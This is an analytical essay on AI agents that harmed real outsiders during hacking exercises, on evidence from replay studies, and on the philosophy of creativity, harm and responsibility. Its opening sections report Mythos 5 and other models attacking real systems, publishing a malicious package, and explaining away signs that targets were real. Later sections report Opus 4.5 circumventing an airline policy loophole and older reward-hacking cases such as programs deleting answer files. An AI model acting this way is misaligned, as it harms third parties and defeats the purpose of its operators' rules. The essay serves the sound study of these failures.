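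The researchers restarted the research model at the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, so when it stopped in July, that was an uncommon outcome, though it had looked like good judgment.

Chance alone didn't determine whether the model stopped. When the researchers made the company look fictitious, the model never stopped. When they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it stopped every time, and when the statement said that the internet was simulated, it never did. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of replays, so adding text may have had a comparatively small effect of its own. Most likely, the model had a strong tendency to stop once it had concluded that its target was real, but a weak tendency to reach that conclusion. However, a planted sentence may work partly as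 an instruction, so the 100% figure probably overstates the tendency to stop somewhat.

Other replays fit this reading. Earlier in the run, the model had deliberated at length about whether the internet was real and decided it was a sealed replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it left them alone but always looked for other targets that might be simulated. When they gave it permission to abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The model seems to have been somewhat reluctant to attack real systems and much more reluctant to leave a task unfinished without permission.

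### Would it have stopped eventually?

A 5.5% chance per ten actions might add up over a long run. If every stretch of ten actions brought a fresh, independent chance of 5.5%, the probability of at least one stop in twenty stretches would be

$$1-(1-0.055)^{20}\approx 0.68.$$

But an agent's earlier reasoning stays in its context or its notes, so the ten-action stretches are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that in 5.5% of continuations the model becomes suspicious enough to stop at once, and in the rest it has permanently concluded that everything is simulated. The probability that it has stopped would then be 5.5% after ten actions and still 5.5% after two hundred. Or suppose that half of all runs have an 11% chance of stopping in each stretch and the other half have none. The average chance across runs is still 5.5%, but the probability of a stop within twenty stretches is about 45%.

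More generally, let $p$ be the chance per stretch, which may differ between runs but stays constant within each. If its average is 5.5%, then

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^{20}\big]\ \le\ 1-(1-0.055)^{20}.$$

Variation between runs can only lower the chance of a stop, because $(1-p)^{20}$ is a convex function of $p$, so 68% is a ceiling under these assumptions. Anthropic doesn't know how far the model's decisions are correlated, and says that if they largely are, the model could plausibly have continued indefinitely. To find out, researchers would need to follow individual runs much further, rather than restart more replays from the same point. The 5.5% was measured just after a real company's name had appeared, and the chance of stopping was probably lower when the evidence was weaker.

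### What moved Mythos 5 and what did not

Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions during its run, most of them on the real internet. In about 1% of them, it clearly labelled the incoming evidence in its written reasoning as a sign of the real internet. It described the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence, without the rest of the run, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so.

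This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. During the run, the model had Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, while the separate instances saw the evidence without that assurance. Someone with good reason to think they are on a film set is right to doubt that the police car outside is real. Still, a careful person would start to question the assurance after hundreds of signs to the contrary, and Mythos 5 never tested it systematically.

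Edited replays give stronger evidence, because they keep the assurance in place and change only the signs that the setting is real. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding more of these signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original route only when the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

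Instructions worked better, but their effect weakened within a few turns. With no reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped in these replays. When a reminder was the last thing in its context, it stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder was followed by one turn of the model's own activity, this fell to 55%, and with three turns to 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A tester could therefore conclude that Mythos 5 nearly always obeys the reminder or that it usually doesn't, depending on whether they checked its next action or waited three turns.

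Opus 4.7 behaved much like Mythos 5 on the surface but responded to different changes. When asked during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. It attacked or browsed the company's site in about 69% of replays without that evidence and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, most of it harmless browsing, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked permission mostly fixed the problem, but would have fixed only part of it for Mythos 5.

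In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had its own incident with Mythos 5 after deliberately giving it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the rate for this test was between roughly 11% and 35%, a far narrower range than one run could give.

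Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the most serious of those runs, in which the model attacked a real person who maintained a piece of software. They restarted the model from its own summary of its work, after adding to that summary up to sixteen pieces of evidence that this person was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every replay, even with all sixteen, which suggests that asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for watching it act. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

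### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. On that account, the models had made an arguably reasonable mistake, and the remedy was to fix the test environments.

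By September Anthropic regretted making "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the replays, Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had explained away, and it barely changed its behaviour when the evidence grew stronger, which undermined the July account. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model was already doing, and recklessness means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

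Anthropic still believes, as it said in July, that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. The internet connection explains how the models could reach outsiders, while misalignment is meant to explain why they attacked them. Anthropic also found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

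Some evidence suggests that training produced the tendency. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting that they were impossible. Anthropic released the other version, which scored slightly worse on safety tests but which staff found much more usable. In a later experiment, a copy with more training on impossible tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving this training out a mistake, although it has not found a definitive root cause.

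Anthropic was investigating its own product, so it matters whether anyone else can confirm its account. The company signed an agreement giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that such investigations should ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR assessed a related document in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August report. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report on the four incidents. The UK institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

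### Starting again from the beginning

Replays that begin halfway through a run are imperfect evidence because the model inherits a transcript in which it has already misbehaved, and it may carry on in the same way. Anthropic therefore also built new simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran models through them from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

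Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of their own. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. These numbers differ from Anthropic's partly because the UK team counted only the last step of an attack, while Anthropic also counted earlier steps, such as faking an identity. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 33% or 0.3% as the rate at which Mythos 5.1 does harm. The finding that Mythos 5 came out worst in both sets of tests is much more reliable.

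A low rate may also have little to do with restraint. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the UK scenarios, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, so it might act differently if the attack were easier.

The larger problem is that these exercises were simulated. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly written that the environment was a simulation, so such runs may overstate what a model would do to real people. But a model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual. In the UK scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of samples, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting a test.

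### Anecdotes and mental vocabulary

In 2025, before any of these incidents, Summerfield and colleagues published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which criticized research into AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too heavily on striking anecdotes, lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for, and were too quick to describe their subjects in human terms.

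In the best-known ape anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Admirers thought Washoe had invented a name for the swan. Sceptics replied that Washoe might have signed about the water and then about the bird, and nobody could tell from that one occasion who was right. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's apparent sentences copied signs a teacher had just made.

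The research model's stop was an anecdote of this kind, though a reassuring one. Summerfield and colleagues worried mainly about exaggerated alarm, but their standard applies equally to good news. Anthropic's September replays meet much of that standard, since they compare real-looking with fake-looking evidence and include a neutral condition. An anecdote is still useful, because a single break-in proves that a model can break in.

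The criticism of mentalistic language is harder to answer. "Recklessness" and "biased reasoning" are words for human failings. Järviniemi and colleagues use "motivated reasoning", in quotation marks, and give two reasons for it. When asked whether the software maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more clearly invalid justifications than less capable models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Every invalid justification also supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

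Anthropic mentions a simpler explanation. Developers train models largely in simulated environments, so a model may assume "this is simulated" whenever it is unsure, whatever it is trying to do. Both this habit and motivated reasoning predict the errors that the researchers saw. To tell them apart, researchers could give the model a task that it could finish only if its surroundings were real. A motivated reasoner should start finding reasons to call them real, while a model with a fixed habit would go on calling them simulated.

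Anthropic looked inside the model with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation contained some indication that the environment was real. But the translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

### Formal tests of agency

Several researchers have tried to supply the missing theory by defining in mathematical terms what it would take for behaviour to count as goal-directed. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg compare two ways of explaining what a system does. A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and supposes that the system acts so as to achieve it. Bayes' rule then says how far the behaviour $x$ favours one over the other:

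$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid x)}{P(\text{device}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid \text{agent})}{P(x\mid \text{device})}\times\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}.$$

Suppose a dot on a grid of 100 squares takes ten steps along the only short route around a wall to a particular square. If it moves at random in four directions, the probability of that path is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. If it is heading for that square and takes the right step 90% of the time, the probability is about 0.35. Because the observer didn't know which of the 100 squares was the goal, this must be divided by 100. The path is still about 3,700 times as probable if the dot has a goal as it is if the dot moves at random. A fixed list of those ten moves would predict the path perfectly, but there are about a million possible lists. Once the observer divides the prior probability equally among them, the fixed-list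 explanation does no better than random movement.

A single step would provide almost no evidence that the dot is an agent. Whichever way it moved, it would be heading towards some square, so the agent explanation would predict that step hardly better than chance. The conclusion also depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how likely each seemed beforehand, which is why the paper calls its definition of agency relative.

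*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. The paper makes a similar distinction in machine learning, where the training process adapts to the effects of actions but the finished network, whose weights no longer change, generally doesn't.

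Language-model agents complicate that last point because they can adapt to what they read during a run without any change to their weights. The test gives a mixed result when applied loosely to Mythos 5. The model took more than a thousand actions to work around obstacles and publish its package, so it adapted readily to whatever affected its chances of finishing the task. It adapted far less to signs that its actions would affect real outsiders. That pattern fits Anthropic's charge of recklessness, and one can describe it without deciding what the model believed.

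Agency may also come in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For one decision among $n$ options, their measure comes to

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta U(d,s)}.$$

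Here $S$ is what the system observes, $D$ is what it does, and $U$ is how well each option serves the goal. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the supposed goal drives the choice. Raising it is like lowering a language model's temperature, which makes the top-scoring token more likely. For example, a mouse that can smell which of two boxes holds cheese scores 1 bit if it always picks the right box, the maximum for a choice between two options. It scores about 0.28 bits if it is right 80% of the time, and zero if it is right 50% of the time.

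A mouse that always turns left scores a full bit if the cheese is always on the left, the same as a mouse that follows the smell. Once the experimenter starts placing the cheese at random, the left-turning mouse's score drops to zero.

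## When is the same outcome a harm, and when is it creative?

An observer may be sure that an agent reliably pursues some goal and still not know whether to admire its methods. Anthropic's November 2025 launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a test in which the model played an airline's customer-service agent. The airline didn't allow changes to its cheapest bookings, so the model planned to move the customer into a more expensive cabin and then change the flight. The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving, but added that similar conduct elsewhere could count as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Whether these verdicts conflict depends on what creativity and harm are, and philosophers disagree about both.

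### Does creativity require value?

In *Creativity in a nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden says a creative idea or object must be "new, surprising, and valuable". An idea only has to be new to the person who has it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains, Newton's calculus would be creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, because Newton didn't copy it.

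Boden thinks people can surprise us by combining familiar ideas, such as a horse and wings, or by exploring what a set of rules allows, as chess players do. More rarely, they change the rules, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. The airline trick combined two steps that the written policy seemed to allow, so it is more like an unusual chess move than Schoenberg's change to the rules.

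Philosophers argue most about whether something must have value to be creative. A random string of letters is new, but few people would call it creative, and Kant remarked that there can be "original nonsense". "Creative" is also usually a compliment, and defenders of the value requirement compare the word to "progress", which we use only for changes we think are good.

Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reply that the nonsense example shows only that newness isn't enough. The missing element could be something other than value, and they think it is mainly imagination. On their account, creative people have many new ideas, reach them by using their imagination, and are motivated to carry them through, but the results may be worthless. William Herschel discovered Uranus, but he also believed that the Moon was like the English countryside and that the Sun was inhabited. Hills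 and Bird find it unrealistic to credit the discovery to creativity and the mistakes to some other trait. They add that we can recognise creativity before we know whether the result was any good. The Britannia Bridge of 1850 used huge iron tubes to increase the longest wrought-iron span from about 10 metres to 140, and we can see that this was creative without knowing whether the railway benefited Anglesey.

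Suppose a thief empties a bank vault by a method nobody has tried before. These views differ on whether the method is creative. David Novitz, who holds that creative things can't be bad, would have to say it isn't. Berys Gaut requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind, so the method qualifies if it is a good way to rob a bank. Paisley Livingston similarly requires that it be an effective means to the thief's end. Hills and Bird would call it creative even if it had failed. Their example is a new torture device that fails because it kills its victims too quickly.

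Novitz's position is the hardest to accept, since the phrase "a creative way to cheat investors" makes perfect sense. On all the other views, an act can be both creative and harmful, so Anthropic's praise doesn't settle whether the trick was bad for the airline. Creativity also isn't always what an employer wants. *Against creativity*, a later paper by Hills and Bird, notes in its abstract that greater creativity is often in tension with producing something of value, and an airline might reasonably prefer a less creative agent at its help desk.

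Gaut adds that something is creative only if an agent made it, so a snowflake can be new and beautiful without being creative. Someone who doubts that language models choose anything could therefore agree that the airline trick was new, surprising and useful but deny that it was creative.

### Harm and the choice of baseline

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. But if the act had not happened, something else would have, and the verdict depends on what that is. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the comparison explicit by choosing a default action, such as giving a patient no drug. Let $a$ be the action taken, $\bar a$ the default action, $y$ what happened, $y^*$ what might have happened under the default, and $U$ how good each result is for the person affected. Leaving out background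 circumstances, the harm is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}.$$

The formula averages the person's shortfall against what might have happened under the default, counting only the cases in which they would have done better.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% survive. The mild drug does no harm, because anyone who dies after taking it would have died without it. But half of the people killed by the risky drug would have lived without it, so its expected harm is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. The risky drug offsets this harm by saving more people who would otherwise have died, 40% of all patients compared with 30% for the mild drug. Doctors systematically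 prefer the mild drug, which survival rates alone don't explain.

In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade she hadn't thought of that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never makes the trade, however large the penalty, and may cancel the investment instead. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving her investment alone, never lowers her expected return, and it makes the trade if the penalty is large enough. The trade is new to Alice, surprising and valuable, and it leaves her no worse off in any outcome.

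Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if the person ends up below the default level and the act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. A diner who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than if the diner had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues think it natural to say that the diner harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the diner merely failed to do the waiter a favour. The causes and the money could be the same in both places, so the difference must come from what the waiter could expect.

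The choice of baseline matters most in the paper's example of a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it within eight seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, the driver. Bob is injured. We can score his outcome as 0.5, a crash into the vehicle as 0, and escaping unhurt as 1.

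The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing. The formula of Richens and colleagues then gives a harm of $\max\{0,\,0-0.5\}=0$, and the swerve left Bob better off. Bob says he would have steered around the vehicle and come away unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the default is to alert the driver, the same crash and injury give a harm of $\max\{0,\,1-0.5\}=0.5$.

Beckers and colleagues can express the manufacturer's defence without denying Bob's injury. If the default level is 1, Bob is below it. The swerve also caused his injury, because their definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the vehicle, and Bob would then have been fine without the swerve. (The same reasoning explains why a heart attack can harm someone whom a cannonball would have killed a millisecond later.) So the car harmed Bob. But it did not "strictly" harm him, because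 they withhold that stronger verdict when the alternative would really have turned out worse. If alerting Bob was a real option and he is as good a driver as he believes, the car did strictly harm him. If people in Bob's position can expect only the least bad result available to the car, the default drops to 0.5 and the swerve did not harm him.

The two teams disagree about which kind of default is better. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the guidelines define the default action, the doctor took it, so the formula gives zero harm even though the patient was clearly harmed. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes classifies harmless acts as harmful and is too hard to compute outside very simple models. The doctor example seems a serious problem for default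 actions, at least when the question is what happened to the patient and not whether the doctor did anything wrong. Neither team offers a rule for picking the default level or action in every case. Beckers and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because leaving the choice open shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer are arguing about.

### The airline case in full

The trick appeared in τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. No real passenger or airline was involved, so the test can show only what the same conduct would mean for real ones. The airline's policy, part of which appears in *τ-bench* (2024), the original test, includes the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." It also lets customers in every class, including basic economy, change cabin if they pay the difference, and it lets those outside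 basic economy change their flights. The booking software doesn't enforce the rules on changing flights, so the agent has to.

In the example Anthropic published, Opus 4.5 went through these rules in its written reasoning. It found that it couldn't change the flights but could change the cabin, then considered what would happen if it changed the cabin first. It concluded: "This would cost more money, but it's a legitimate path within the policy!"

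Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, describes a second route. The model would cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. When a simulated customer needed to change travel dates after a death in the family, it wrote "This is heartbreaking." Anthropic concluded that empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. That conclusion relied on what the model wrote about itself, and Anthropic later regretted relying on the same kind of evidence in the hacking incidents. The behaviour recurred in several versions of the model that Anthropic saved during training, so it was probably a real tendency rather than chance.

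The upgrade is clearly better for the customer than a refusal, as long as the agent explains the price and the customer thinks the new flight is worth it. A customer who needs to get to a funeral probably won't care whether the airline meant to allow it.

Whether the airline gains or loses depends on the baseline. Suppose the basic ticket cost $150, upgrading it to economy costs another $70, and a new ticket for the later flight costs $300. With the upgrade, the airline collects $220. If the agent had refused and the customer had flown as booked, the airline would have collected $150, so by that baseline it gains $70. If the customer had given up the first ticket and bought a new one, the airline would have collected $450, so by that baseline it loses $230. If the baseline is a default level of well-being, the airline neither gains nor loses. An airline that sells flexibility as part of an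 economy ticket can expect the economy fare from anyone who uses that flexibility, and it received that fare.

Anthropic reports that the model's plan sometimes included moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards. If the airline then refunded the $70, the customer would have got the flexibility for free. That is much closer to cheating the airline, even if each step is within the rules.

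*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) checks the benchmark's airline policy clause by clause and finds that it doesn't say whether a customer who has upgraded from basic economy may then change flights. Cao, who works at the travel-technology company Amadeus, considers both readings defensible, but the benchmark's answer key accepts only a refusal. Two of the 50 airline tasks depend on this gap. Across three other companies' models, some agents attempted the workaround and others refused it, and the answer key marked 1 of 12 runs correct on one of these tasks and 6 of 12 on the other. A test with one correct answer per task can't give credit for an answer that nobody considered, but a failing mark doesn't show that the answer was wrong.

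The benchmark's maintainers have since revised both tasks by changing the instructions for each simulated customer, without changing the policy. According to Cao, they now permit the workaround in one task and expect a refusal in the other, although the same policy clause applies to both. Cao argues that adding one clarifying sentence to the policy would have worked better, because it would also cover future tasks.

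Many of the test's problems were unrelated to this trick. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original version. When Anthropic corrected a range of errors in τ²-bench, including the benchmark's handling of the loopholes, Opus 4.5's airline score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the smaller Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%. Anthropic chose those corrections, and its newest model gained the most from them. Even so, Cao's independent audit supports the view that the original answer key was too narrow.

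Anthropic, as the developer, had reasons to see the trick as creative and as harmful. Its launch post, which was meant to sell the model, called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The system card, more reserved, described a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. Companies that buy access to the model may want an agent that finds unexpected ways to help their customers but also respects the purpose of their rules. The airline case is awkward for Anthropic because the model helped the customer in a way that undermined the purpose of the airline's rules.

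In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi asked whom the model was supposed to be aligned to. The trick looked to thezvi like "munchkining rather than reward hacking". Munchkining is gamers' slang for taking every advantage the rules allow. Human airline staff had done the same for thezvi, who was grateful. Thezvi argued that an agent should obey an explicit instruction to follow the spirit of the rules, but if an airline has given no such instruction and dislikes the result, it should fix the rule.

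Anthropic tested roughly that remedy. When the policy made clear that its purpose was to prevent indirect as well as direct modifications, the model stopped using the loopholes. This is fairly good evidence that the model wasn't determined to help customers regardless of the airline's interests, but it doesn't show that the model had misunderstood the original policy. A person who reads that basic economy tickets can't be changed will probably guess why. The model may have inferred the reason too, but treated it as not binding because the policy didn't state it.

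### Older cases

Researchers had collected similar cases long before language models were used at help desks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of the term: behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its main example is a robot arm from 2017 that was supposed to learn to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm's designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and stacking it was hard, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face and earned the reward.

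Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Both systems learned by trial and error to maximise a reward, and both found something their designers hadn't expected. The difference is that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted, while the robot was rewarded for a measurement that usually goes along with a stacked block. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable.

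That may be too pessimistic about these two cases. The designers could tell at once that an upside-down block wasn't what they wanted. Judging the outcome is harder when the designers have several purposes, or none that covers the case. Krakovna and colleagues note that the flipped block is a good sign to someone testing whether a learning algorithm can find high rewards, but a bad sign to someone who wants blocks stacked. For Gaut, too, the flip is good as a way to earn the reward but useless as a way to stack blocks, so whether it is creative depends on which of these we judge it as.

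Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed computer programs or simulated creatures by copying the most successful ones with random changes. They count something as creative if it is original and effective, and they note that we often call lawyers creative for finding loopholes. Among their cases:

- In 1994 Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping that they would learn to walk. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.
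- A program that was supposed to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, because the test checked only that the output was not out of order.
- Another evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers. The test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.
- A lens system beat two families of designs that were thought to be the best by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

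Nobody would buy the lens, but it did no damage, and the engineers learned from it that they had forgotten to write down a requirement. The program that deleted the answer files destroyed something its makers needed. Both are examples of specification gaming, so we can't tell from that label alone whether anyone was harmed.

### One act under many descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who is moving his arm up and down, operating a pump, filling a house's water tank and, because someone has poisoned the source, poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe argued that this is one action with four true descriptions. Donald Davidson made the same point in 1963 about someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Some later philosophers, notably Alvin Goldman, counted these as separate acts but agreed that all of them happened.

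Anscombe and Davidson added that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. In Davidson's example, a person intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a prowler. Similarly, a single act by Opus 4.5 can be described as upgrading a cabin, helping a distressed customer, getting around a restriction or failing a test item. If the model has intentions at all, it got around the restriction intentionally, because in its reasoning it quoted the rule and then looked for another way to reach the result the rule blocked. It showed no sign of intending to fail the test or of having considered the airline's revenue.

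The same action can therefore be both "creative problem solving" and "circumventing the policy". Using only the first description can mislead readers by leaving out the effect on the airline, while using only the second can mislead them by leaving out the effect on the customer.

Unlike intention, harm doesn't depend on how the act is described. If the airline is $230 worse off than it would have been, redescribing the act doesn't change that. People who disagree about whether it was harmed are disagreeing about the baseline or the facts.

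### Questions to ask about a surprising act

The disputes so far suggest four things to consider. Value has to be value for someone or for some purpose, so it matters whose goal the act served. Loopholes arise where the written rules don't match their purpose, so it matters what those in charge permitted. Harm requires someone who is worse off and a baseline to compare them with. Consent also matters, because people may knowingly accept a loss or a risk of one. A patient who chooses a risky drug after hearing the odds has less reason to complain than one whose doctor gave it to them secretly.

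The table applies these questions to the airline upgrade, move 37, the Lego block and another anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected. The new anecdote comes from a 1997 university competition in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by making moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

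| | Airline upgrade | Move 37 | Flipped Lego block | Distant tic-tac-toe move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal did it serve? | The customer's | The designers' | Nobody's | Its programmers' |
| What was permitted? | Each step, but perhaps not the combination | Any legal move | Anything that earned the reward | Any square on the board |
| Who bore the cost? | The airline, if anyone | Lee Sedol | The researchers, in wasted effort | The other competitors |
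| Had they consented? | To each step, by writing the policy | Yes, by playing | No | To playing, but hardly to this |
| What would otherwise have happened? | A refusal | A more ordinary move | Further attempts at stacking | An ordinary game |

Move 37 is the clearest success, and few people would say that AlphaGo harmed Lee by playing it, even though he lost. A default level of well-being explains why. A player is entitled to a fair game but not to a win, so losing didn't put Lee below the default. If the default is instead the action of playing an ordinary move, AlphaGo did harm him, because he would probably have done better against that move. The tic-tac-toe players also agreed to a contest they might lose, but they expected any loss to come from being outplayed. Whether the distant move was brilliant or unsporting depends mostly on what they agreed to by entering a contest with an unlimited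 board.

In the airline case, the answers favour the upgrade as long as the customer stays in the more expensive cabin. The customer gets the flight, the airline gets the higher fare it charges for flexibility, and the policy permits each step. It is reasonable to call that creative and to say that the airline suffered little or no harm. If the customer is then moved back down for a refund, the airline loses the extra fare, and the charge of gaming the rules becomes much stronger. Cancelling and rebooking is also more doubtful. The policy lists conditions for cancelling a flight, such as having booked within the last 24 hours, and Cao found it unclear whether they restrict cancellation itself or only the refund.

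An action that serves its stated goal and stays within its permissions is still a harm if it hurts outsiders who never consented. The thank-you emails served the organisers' stated goal, but Rob Pike had never agreed to take part. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published during its hacking exercise is a more serious example. It was an inventive solution, and it would have harmed nobody on a sealed network. But the model published it on the real internet, where it gave the model access to the database of a security firm that had no part in the exercise. The model had written that the whole setting was simulated, which may affect how much anyone should be blamed but doesn't change what happened to the firm.

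## Are makers and users to blame for what they did not foresee?

Nobody at Anthropic chose the security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered or expected the model to reach it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame for a harm like that. The debate began with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argued that machines that learn would increasingly do things for which no human could fairly be held responsible.

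### The argument for a gap

The maker of an ordinary lift fixes the rules by which it moves. The maker can therefore work out in advance what the lift will do, and can fairly take the blame if it traps somebody. Andreas Matthias was writing about neural networks, programs that evolve by trial and selection, and software agents, all of which can change their own rules while they run. The argument goes roughly like this:

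1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control or predict a machine that changes its own rules as it operates.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the things such machines do.

Many philosophers dispute the third premise, but the part of the argument about humans depends on the first two. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines and so would have to face the responsibility gap.

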